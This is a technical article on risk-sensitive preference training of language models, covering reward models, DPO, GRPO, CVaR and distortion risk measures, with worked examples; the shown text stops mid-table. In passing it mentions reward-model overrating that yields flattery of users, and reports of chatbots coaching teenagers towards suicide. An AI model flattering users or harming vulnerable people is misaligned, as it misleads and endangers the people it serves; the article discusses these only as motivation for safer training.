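# Risk-sensitive preference optimisation of language models: distortion measures, gradients and resulting policies

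## How language models are trained on preferences

Preference optimisation adjusts a language model so that people like its responses better. A model that has only been through pretraining, where it learns to continue text from the web, makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1, a large open model. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model names the president, then continues with text about an executive order, a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3, a model of the same size that has gone through preference training and other later stages, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

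The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a scoring function to human judgements and then trains the language model to raise its average score. Risk-sensitive preference optimisation keeps most of this method but replaces the average with another summary of the scores, such as the mean of the worst tenth or the expected best score among several sampled responses.

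In early RLHF, engineers fine-tuned the pretrained model on example answers, fitted the scoring function, and then trained the model against it with reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods carried over to ChatGPT, Lambert gives roughly 10,000 examples for the fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the scoring function and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Recipes in 2026 are longer, and several developers now train a set of specialist models and distil them into one. In mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer often replaces human judgement.

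Reinforcement learning calls the thing it trains a policy. Here the policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product, which Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write as

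$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written.

### From comparisons to a reward model

To build a preference dataset, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. These judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, but they do not include the scores that reinforcement learning needs.

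The Bradley-Terry model supplies one. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength $p_i$, and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into a statement about a reward $r$ that can take any value:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

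Two responses with equal rewards each get half of the judges' votes. A response whose reward is higher by 1 gets 73% of the votes, and one whose reward is higher by 3 gets 95%.

To build the reward model, engineers usually take a copy of the language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. They then choose the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

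$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

on average over the pairs. Lambert notes that the usual practice is a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

The formula determines only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that standard training aims at. An answer to a tax question and a poem written on request are therefore not necessarily equally good if both get a reward of 2. These arbitrary offsets don't affect which policy has the highest average reward, because they add the same constant to every policy's average. They matter more when someone pools rewards from many prompts and selects the lowest, because the offsets then partly determine which prompts are selected.

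### The objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step would be to train the policy to score as high as possible. The trouble is that the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what annotators compared, and a policy under strong pressure can drift to text where the scores are wrong. The standard objective therefore includes a charge for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

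Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained policy closer to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also preserves variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

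This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The number $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and putting that into the objective turns it into

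$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The policy appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

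Suppose the reference policy gives a mediocre answer with reward 0 nine times in ten and a good answer with reward 1 the rest of the time. The optimal policy gives the good answer 23% of the time at $\beta = 1$, about 45% at $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference policy assigns an answer zero probability, the optimal policy does too, however high the reward.

### Training on pairs directly

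Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets around this by reading the solution backwards. The rearranged formula above expresses the reward through the optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of policies. Putting the trainable policy in the place of $\pi^*$ gives each response an implicit reward, $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $\hat r$ in place of $r$, averaged over the stored pairs:

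$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

One stage of classification replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Each training step makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. The weight is large for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly and small for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the language model could degenerate. With the weighting, DPO did at least as well as conventional RLHF at summarising, single-turn dialogue and controlling sentiment, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

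In its original form, DPO learns from preference pairs collected before training. Winata and colleagues class such methods as offline, while online methods sample new responses from the policy during training. The distinction matters for risk because the DPO loss contains no average over the rewards of the policy's own responses that could be replaced, so a risk-sensitive version has to put the extra weight elsewhere. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) exclude DPO from their framework on similar grounds, since it replaces the expected-reward objective that their framework starts from.

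### The policy gradient

Online methods improve the average reward by following its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest. Parameters affect the average only through the probabilities of responses, and sampling a token is a discrete choice that calculus cannot pass through. A simple identity solves the problem. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

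The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling. We draw some responses, score them, multiply the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward, and take a small step along the mean of these products. To include the KL penalty, engineers commonly subtract $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward before multiplying.

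In this raw form the estimate is very noisy. If every reward happens to lie between 10 and 11, every sampled response gets a strong push upwards, and the useful signal is the small difference between the pushes. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled response. This leaves the expected gradient alone, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

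The natural baseline is the policy's average reward on that prompt. The reward minus this baseline is the advantage, $A$. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Shen and colleagues define the advantage more generally, at any point in a sequence of actions, as the expected return after a particular action minus the expected return from the same point under the policy as a whole.

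Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, trains a second network to predict it at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and lets them serve as one another's yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

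With four responses scoring 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is about 1.87, and the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. When the reward is given only at the end of a response, every token in that response gets the same advantage. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used groups of 64 responses and a $\beta$ of 0.04. Like PPO, GRPO removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value at sampling time, but it puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

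Lambert describes a leave-one-out variant that compares each response with the mean of the others, which gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Its advantages are the mean-subtracted ones times $G/(G-1)$, so subtracting the group mean changes the expected gradient only by a constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because a prompt on which the rewards differ by hundredths then produces advantages as large as one on which they differ by whole points. GRPO thus already departs somewhat from the plain average over prompts, though within a single prompt it still weighs rewards above and below the mean in proportion to their distance from it.

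The KL penalty has become less common. Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning tasks switch it off, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on models that use tools to solve mathematics problems, is a recent example. When $\beta$ is zero, the closed form above no longer applies, and the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response or, if several tie, divides it among them in any way.

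### Rewards as a distribution

When a policy answers the same prompt many times, its rewards vary in ways that the mean doesn't capture. Two functions describe this variation. The cumulative distribution function $F(t)$ is the probability that the reward is at most $t$. The quantile at level $u$, written $Q(u)$, is the lowest reward $t$ at which $F(t)$ reaches $u$.

Picture ten equally likely responses with rewards −2, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Plot reward along the floor and probability up the wall, and $F$ is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1. To find $F(0)$, stand at 0 on the floor and look up to the stair, which is at height 0.3. To find the quantile at level 0.5, start halfway up the wall, walk across until you meet the staircase and look down, which gives 1. The mean, 1.2, is the average of the quantiles over all heights:

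$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,du.$$

Every height counts equally in this integral, and distortion measures are ways of making them count unequally.

Two policies with different reward distributions can have the same average reward on a prompt. Suppose policy A's responses have a reward of 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, while policy B's have a reward of 1.5 90% of the time and −3.5 the other 10%. Both average 1. The policies have identical rewards in the upper half of the distribution. Policy B is ahead by 1 between the 0.1 and 0.5 quantiles and behind by 4 below the 0.1 quantile, so its gain of 0.4 × 1 cancels its loss of 0.1 × 4. The drop from 1.5 to −3.5 is severe on the Bradley-Terry scale, since annotators would choose the better response more than 99% of the time.

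*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the expected return a risk-neutral criterion because it ignores everything about the reward distribution except its mean. Policies A and B both have a mean reward of 1, so the standard objective gives them the same value if they are equally far from the reference policy. Its reward term also doesn't favour shifting from B towards A, because every mixture of the two has the same mean.

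## Why one might not maximise the average reward

The standard objective gives policies A and B the same value, but a developer may have good reason to prefer one. Suppose the prompt asks for a safe dose of a medicine, and the response with a reward of −3.5 recommends a dangerous dose. Policy B produces that response one time in ten, and its good answers to other patients don't help the patient who received the dangerous one.

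*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about toxic text. It criticises a common safety method that keeps the expected harmfulness of outputs below a limit, because the scores of harmless outputs can offset those of harmful ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the criticism. Both papers replace the mean with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. At $\alpha = 0.1$, policy A has a CVaR of 0.5 and policy B has a CVaR of −3.5. Liu, Wu and colleagues name medical advice, legal assistance and disaster management as uses where even a small probability of severe harm may be unacceptable. They would use a larger $\alpha$ for casual conversation or creative writing, where too much caution reduces helpfulness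 and variety.

The KL penalty already guards against a different problem, in which training drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery of the user and needless length among the results. It also cites earlier experiments in which the reward model's scores diverged during training from those of a stronger model used as a proxy for human judgement. A cautious developer would penalise responses whose true reward is uncertain. This requires several reward models or one that outputs a distribution, because an ordinary reward model gives a single number with no indication of its reliability. Concentrating on the worst tenth of sampled responses does little to prevent overrating, since overrated responses receive scores near the top.

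Averages can also hide who is badly served. If half of the annotators prefer a response to its rival 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time, its average win rate is 50%, the same as if every annotator chose it half the time. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, make this point about annotators and add that good average performance can mask systematic failure on some prompts. They connect this with reports of chatbots that coached teenagers towards suicide or drew adults into weeks of delusion. Such reports show that severe harm can fall on a small number of users, but they do not by themselves establish that averaging over preferences caused it.

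The last reason favours policy B. Some systems draw several responses and keep one, for instance when a program can check which solution to a coding problem works. A bad draw then only wastes some computing time. The expected reward of the best draw is 1.25 under policy A and 1.45 under policy B with two draws, and 1.44 and 1.50 with four. A developer of such a system has reason to be risk-seeking, provided the check is reliable. If the response is instead chosen using a flawed reward model, taking the highest score tends to select a response whose reward is overestimated.

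### Naming what varies

These reasons concern different random quantities, so the term "risk-averse" is unclear unless the quantity is specified. The table lists the possible quantities, including one that matters because language models generate text one token at a time.

| What varies | What its bad tail contains | What aversion to it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled response | The lowest-scoring responses that the policy gives to a prompt | Make those responses rarer, usually at some cost to the average |
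| Reward model's error | Responses that score well but deserve a low reward | Lower the reward of responses that the model may be overrating |
| Annotator | People or groups who strongly dislike a response that others favour | Favour responses to which few people object |
| Prompt | Prompts on which the policy does badly | Shift training towards those prompts |
| Next token | Continuations from which the response will probably end badly | Steer away from openings that an unlucky token can ruin |

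Aversion to risk in one of these quantities does not protect against risk in the others. A policy that always gives the same response to a prompt has no response risk, yet annotators may disagree about that response and the reward model's score for it may be badly wrong. Rare harm and the practice of drawing several responses and keeping one both concern the sampled response, but the latter puts the extra weight on the good tail.

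Response risk and next-token risk both come from the policy's own sampling. In text generation, the state after a token is the earlier text with that token added, which Chaudhary and colleagues write as a transition with probability 1. By contrast, a robot that decides to step forward may slip, so even a fixed decision has an uncertain result. Response risk applies the risk measure once, to the finished response, while next-token risk applies it again at every token, as in the nested measures of Zhang and colleagues.

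Whether a risk measure changes the goal of training can depend on the quantity it is applied to. Horwitz and colleagues treat preference training as a game in which a policy's responses compete with an opponent's, and they allow separate risk attitudes to the prompt, the sampled pair of responses, the annotator group and the opponent. Their loss is a squared error that is zero when the policy matches a target on every pair. Giving some prompts or pairs extra weight therefore affects only the course of training, while aversion to annotator or opponent risk changes the target. This distinction is specific to their loss and does not hold for the reward objective, where CVaR over sampled responses can change the best policy.

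### If the reward were a utility

Decision theory supplies the main objection to replacing the average. Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice, holds that a rational agent ranks gambles by their average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this in 1944 from four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out. Completeness requires the agent to be able to rank any two gambles, and transitivity requires the rankings to fit together. Continuity requires that if $L_2$ lies between $L_1$ and $L_3$, some mixture of $L_1$ and $L_3$ is exactly as good as $L_2$. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses their order:

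$$L_1 \succcurlyeq L_2 \iff \{L_1, p;\; L_3, 1-p\} \succcurlyeq \{L_2, p;\; L_3, 1-p\} \qquad (0 < p \le 1).$$

An agent who obeys all four has a utility function whose average reproduces all these rankings. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

These utilities come from choices between gambles, so they already account for how much someone dreads the worst outcome. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If you find a middling outcome exactly as good as a 90% chance of the best and a 10% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.9. Someone who dreads the worst outcome will want a higher chance of the best before accepting the gamble, so the middling outcome will have a utility closer to 1.

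If −3.5, 0.5 and 1.5 were utilities of this kind, the person would be indifferent between policies A and B, because their averages are equal. If someone preferred A for its milder worst case, then −3.5 would be too high a utility for the dangerous response. The right remedy would be to lower that number, and applying a risk measure as well would count the same fear twice.

Rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry model are not utilities of this kind. Annotators compare two definite responses, not gambles, so their judgements don't show which risks they would accept. The reward gap between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks one over the other. If 99% of annotators prefer a correctly spelt answer to the same answer with a glaring misspelling, the gap is 4.6. If 99% prefer a safe dose to an obviously lethal one, the gap is also 4.6. If the error in the dose is subtler,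 so that only 60% notice it and the rest prefer the wrong dose, the gap is 0.4.

The unit of the reward scale also depends on how consistently people judge. If annotators became careful enough to double all the log-odds, every reward gap would double even though nobody's values had changed. Hahami and colleagues observe that Bradley-Terry training turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same hard label, which makes the fitted probabilities less trustworthy in practice.

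The log-odds also do not always reflect considered judgement. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies annotators who attend to only part of what matters and fall back on defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. Exact Bradley-Terry scores exist only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For example, if 60% prefer response 1 to response 2 and 60% prefer response 2 to response 3, then 69% must prefer 1 to 3. A default can satisfy this condition, and the fitted reward then includes its effect. If considered judgement adds 0.5 to the log-odds of preferring one response to another and the default subtracts 0.8, the fitted gap is −0.3, and the reward model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

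This defeats the objection's premise, but it does not by itself justify CVaR or any other risk measure. If the misspelt answer and the lethal dose receive the same score, no function of the scores can distinguish them, whether it averages the scores or selects the worst tenth. If the scores instead rank harms correctly but understate the severe ones, a developer could stretch the lower end of the scale and still maximise an average. Expected utility theory handles aversion to financial risk the same way, with a utility function that rises more slowly as wealth grows.

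### Yaari's dual theory

A second reply is that people's attitudes to risk do not always come from how much they value each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a chance at a very large gain. Under expected utility theory, both preferences imply that the second cup is worth less than the first, which is false for the second drinker.

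*The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) offers a theory for people like the second drinker. It drops independence for mixtures of probabilities and requires it for mixtures of payments instead. Mixing the probabilities of policies A and B means flipping a fair coin to decide which policy answers, which gives a reward of −3.5 with probability 0.05, 0.5 with probability 0.25 and 1.5 with probability 0.7. Mixing their payments means lining up the two reward distributions from worst to best and averaging them rank by rank, which gives −1.5 in the lowest tenth, 1 in the next four tenths and 1.5 in the upper half. Yaari's axiom requires that averaging each of two gambles with the same third gamble in this way never reverses the order of the two.

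EconPort's *The Dual Theory*, an entry in an online economics handbook, states what follows when this axiom joins the assumptions that only the distribution of payoffs matters, that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and that a better distribution never ranks lower. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent must rank gambles by

$$V_g(r) = \int_0^1 g\big(P(r > t)\big)\,dt,$$

where $g$ is a continuous function that never decreases. With $g(p) = p$ this is the ordinary mean. Payoffs enter as they are, while $g$ alters the probability of exceeding each level, so the attitude to risk has moved from the outcomes to the probabilities.

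The function $g(p) = p^3$ shrinks small probabilities of doing well by a far larger factor than large ones. For rewards outside the unit interval, a policy's value is its lowest reward plus each further gain multiplied by the altered probability of getting it. Policy A is worth $0.5 + 0.5^3 \times 1 = 0.625$, and policy B is worth $-3.5 + 0.9^3 \times 5 = 0.145$. An agent using $g$ therefore prefers A, even though the two policies have the same mean reward and no reward has been changed.

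The same function accounts for a pattern of choice that expected utility cannot. In a problem due to the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. Most also prefer \$1 million for certain to a gamble that pays \$1 million with probability 0.89, \$5 million with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.01. Let $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utilities of nothing, \$1 million and \$5 million. The first preference requires $0.1u_5 + 0.01u_0 > 0.11u_1$ and the second requires the reverse, so no utilities satisfy both. With $g(p) = p^3$ and values in millions, the 10% chance of \$5 million is worth 0.005 and the 11% chance of \$1 million is worth 0.0013. The certain \$1 million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.974, so both preferences match what most people choose.

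The most widely discussed drawback of giving up independence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is inconsistency over time, which the Allais gambles illustrate. Suppose a first draw pays \$1 million with probability 0.89, and otherwise the agent chooses between a certain \$1 million and a 10/11 chance of \$5 million. Before the draw, an agent with $g(p) = p^3$ plans to take the certain million, because it values that plan at \$1 million and the plan to gamble at \$0.974 million. If the draw doesn't pay, the gamble is worth $5 \times (10/11)^3 = 3.76$ million dollars, so the agent now prefers it. A language model makes a series of such choices as it writes, so a risk measure over the whole response can favour one continuation at the start and another halfway through. Nested measures avoid this by applying the risk attitude at every token, but this changes the objective.

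Critics also argue that agents who reject independence may turn down free information. According to EconPort, the dual theory creates its own anomalies, which mirror those of expected utility. Yaari derives a distorted average from axioms as explicit as those behind the ordinary average, but philosophers still dispute whether a rational agent may accept his axioms.

### Pooling rewards from different prompts

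Yaari's payoffs are sums of money, which mean the same in every gamble. Bradley-Terry rewards can't be compared across prompts in this way, because the preference data leave an additive constant $c(x)$ undetermined for each prompt $x$.

The constant drops out of the expected-reward gradient just as a baseline does. It is also harmless to CVaR within one prompt, because

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(r(x,Y) + c(x)\big) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(r(x,Y)\big) + c(x), \qquad Y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x).$$

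Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves the same responses in the lower tail, and the added term does not depend on the policy's parameters. A problem arises if one pools responses to several prompts and takes those with the lowest rewards, because the constant can differ between prompts and so change which responses are in the tail.

Suppose the policy gives five answers to a tax question, with rewards −3, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and writes five poems on request, with rewards 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The answer at −3 is badly wrong. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the pooled tail consists of the worst two of the ten responses. Three reward models that differ only in the constant for the poem prompt give three different tails:

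| Constant added to the poems | Rewards of the poems | Worst two of the ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | Tax answer at −3, poem at 0 |
| −6 | −6, −5.5, −5, −4.5, −4 | Poems at −6 and −5.5 |
| +4 | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | Tax answers at −3 and 1 |

With a constant of −6, training ignores the badly wrong tax answer and works on two poems. With +4, it treats a passable tax answer as one of the two worst responses. A developer could not use the usual kind of preference data to choose between the three reward models, since they all fit the annotators' choices equally well. Taking the worst fifth within each prompt selects the tax answer at −3 and the weakest poem, whichever constant is used. A real reward model is one network that scores all prompts, so its constants will not be as arbitrary as these, but the loss does not control them.

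Published methods that optimise CVaR differ in whether they apply it to the whole batch or within each prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues draw a batch of prompts, generate one completion for each and, after an initial phase, update the policy only on the completions with the lowest returns in the batch. They want the policy to concentrate on "hazardous prompts", and their method responds to prompt risk and response risk together. Liu and colleagues compute CVaR within each prompt and then average over prompts. They describe Chaudhary and colleagues' method as pursuing the same objective, but one completion per prompt is not enough to estimate the worst tenth of the responses to that prompt.

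Chaudhary and colleagues avoid the problem of arbitrary constants because their rewards come from sentiment and toxicity classifiers, which score every text on one scale. The problem will arise if their procedure is used with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Liu and colleagues' approach avoids it with either kind of reward because it trains a network to predict a separate tail threshold for each prompt, and the threshold can absorb the constant.

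One could also subtract the reference policy's average reward on each prompt before pooling. This cancels the constant, but the worst responses are then those that score furthest below the reference policy's average on the same prompt. A prompt on which the reference policy always gives harmful answers would therefore look normal. To find such prompts, a developer needs scores whose zero means the same thing on every prompt, such as those from a toxicity classifier or a program that checks answers.

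## Distortion risk measures and their relatives

Yaari's formula is for payoffs between 0 and 1. Rewards can be negative, so the general definition of a distortion risk measure counts gains and losses from zero:

$$\rho_g(R) = \int_0^\infty g\big(P(R>t)\big)\,dt \;-\; \int_{-\infty}^0 \Big[1-g\big(P(R>t)\big)\Big]\,dt.$$

The distortion function $g$ increases from $g(0)=0$ to $g(1)=1$. If no reward is lower than $m$, the formula simplifies to

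$$\rho_g(R) = m + \int_m^\infty g\big(P(R>t)\big)\,dt,$$

which is the rule that gave the values of policies A and B under $p^3$. Wang and Ziegel (2014), in *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability*, trace the formula through economics, insurance pricing and finance, where it goes by different names. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use "distortion" for something unrelated, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the learned policy.

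### The same measure as a weighted average of quantiles

The mean is the average of all quantiles with equal weights. A distortion measure changes the weights:

$$\rho_g(R) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,g'(1-u)\,du.$$

The weights add up to one, because the integral of $g'$ from 0 to 1 is $g(1)-g(0)=1$.

To see that the two forms agree, take a $g$ with a slope $g'$ and write $g(P(R>t))$ as the area under that slope from 0 to $P(R>t)$. Substituting $s=1-u$ gives

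$$g\big(P(R>t)\big) = \int_0^{P(R>t)} g'(s)\,ds = \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{u>F(t)\}\,g'(1-u)\,du,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The condition $u>F(t)$ is the same as $Q(u)>t$. Now integrate over $t$ from $m$ upwards and swap the order of integration. For each $u$, the condition $Q(u)>t$ holds over a stretch of length $Q(u)-m$, so

$$m+\int_m^\infty g\big(P(R>t)\big)\,dt = m + \int_0^1 \big(Q(u)-m\big)\,g'(1-u)\,du = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,g'(1-u)\,du.$$

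The quantile form also lets us compute $\rho_g$ by averaging $Q(u)$ over draws of $u$ with density $g'(1-u)$, instead of the uniform draws that give the mean. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes risk-sensitive methods that do this with a learned quantile function.

### The measures in common use

In the table, $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the user chooses the numbers $\kappa$, $\eta$, $a$ and $b$, with $0<\eta<1$ and $0\le a<b\le 1$.

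| Measure | $g(s)$ | Weight on quantile $u$ | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $s$ | 1 | Neutral |
| Value-at-risk at level $\alpha$ | 1 if $s>1-\alpha$, otherwise 0 | All of it at $u=\alpha$ | Mixed |
| CVaR at level $\alpha$ | $\max\{0,\,1-(1-s)/\alpha\}$ | $1/\alpha$ up to $\alpha$, then 0 | Averse |
| Worst-of-$k$ | $s^k$ | $k(1-u)^{k-1}$ | Averse |
| Best-of-$k$ | $1-(1-s)^k$ | $k\,u^{k-1}$ | Seeking |
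| Wang transform | $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(s)-\kappa)$ | $\exp(-\kappa\,\Phi^{-1}(u)-\kappa^2/2)$ | Averse if $\kappa>0$, seeking if $\kappa<0$ |
| Range value-at-risk from $a$ to $b$ | $\min\{1,\,\max\{0,\,(s-1+b)/(b-a)\}\}$ | $1/(b-a)$ between $a$ and $b$, otherwise 0 | Mixed |
| Inverse-S weighting | $s^\eta/(s^\eta+(1-s)^\eta)^{1/\eta}$ | $g'(1-u)$, large near 0 and near 1 | Mixed |

Value-at-risk is the quantile at level $\alpha$. It does not depend on how bad the outcomes below that quantile are, which is the main reason to prefer CVaR.

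The worst-of-$k$ reward is the lowest of $k$ independent rewards. It exceeds $t$ if all of them do, which has probability $P(R>t)^k$. The best-of-$k$ reward is the highest, and it exceeds $t$ if at least one of them does, which has probability $1-(1-P(R>t))^k$. The distortion function $p^3$ therefore gives the expected lowest reward in three draws.

The Wang transform, introduced by the insurance mathematician Shaun Wang, equals the mean minus $\kappa$ standard deviations if rewards follow a normal distribution. It gives every quantile a nonzero weight, whereas CVaR ignores everything above its threshold. Vijayan and Prashanth (2021), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures*, object to CVaR for this reason and because it treats all outcomes below the threshold alike.

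Range value-at-risk averages the quantiles between two levels. *Robust distortion riskmetrics under symmetry, unimodality, and Wasserstein constraints* (2026) gives its distortion function. The measure could suit a developer who thinks the most extreme scores are mostly reward model errors, but it would also discard the score of a rare response that really is dangerous.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy's responses to a prompt have rewards −4, 0, 1 and 3, each with probability 1/4. The probability of exceeding $t$ is 0.75 for levels from −4 up to 0, then 0.5 up to 1, then 0.25 up to 3. These stretches have lengths 4, 1 and 2, so every distortion measure of this policy is

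$$\rho_g = -4 + 4\,g(0.75) + 1\,g(0.5) + 2\,g(0.25).$$

For CVaR at 0.4, $g(0.75) = 1-0.25/0.4 = 0.375$, and $g$ is zero at 0.5 and 0.25. Putting the values of each $g$ into the formula gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean} &= -4 + 4(0.75) + 0.5 + 2(0.25) = 0,\\
\text{CVaR at } 0.4 &= -4 + 4(0.375) + 0 + 0 = -2.5,\\
\text{worst-of-2} &= -4 + 4(0.5625) + 0.25 + 2(0.0625) = -1.375,\\
\text{best-of-2} &= -4 + 4(0.9375) + 0.75 + 2(0.4375) = 1.375.
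\end{aligned}$$

The quantile form gives the same numbers. Each reward covers a quarter of the quantile scale, and its weight is how much $g$ changes over that quarter. The reward of −4 gets $g(1)-g(0.75)$, the reward of 0 gets $g(0.75)-g(0.5)$, and so on.

| Measure | Weight on −4 | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Weight on 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
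| Value-at-risk at 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Worst-of-2 | 0.4375 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | −1.375 |
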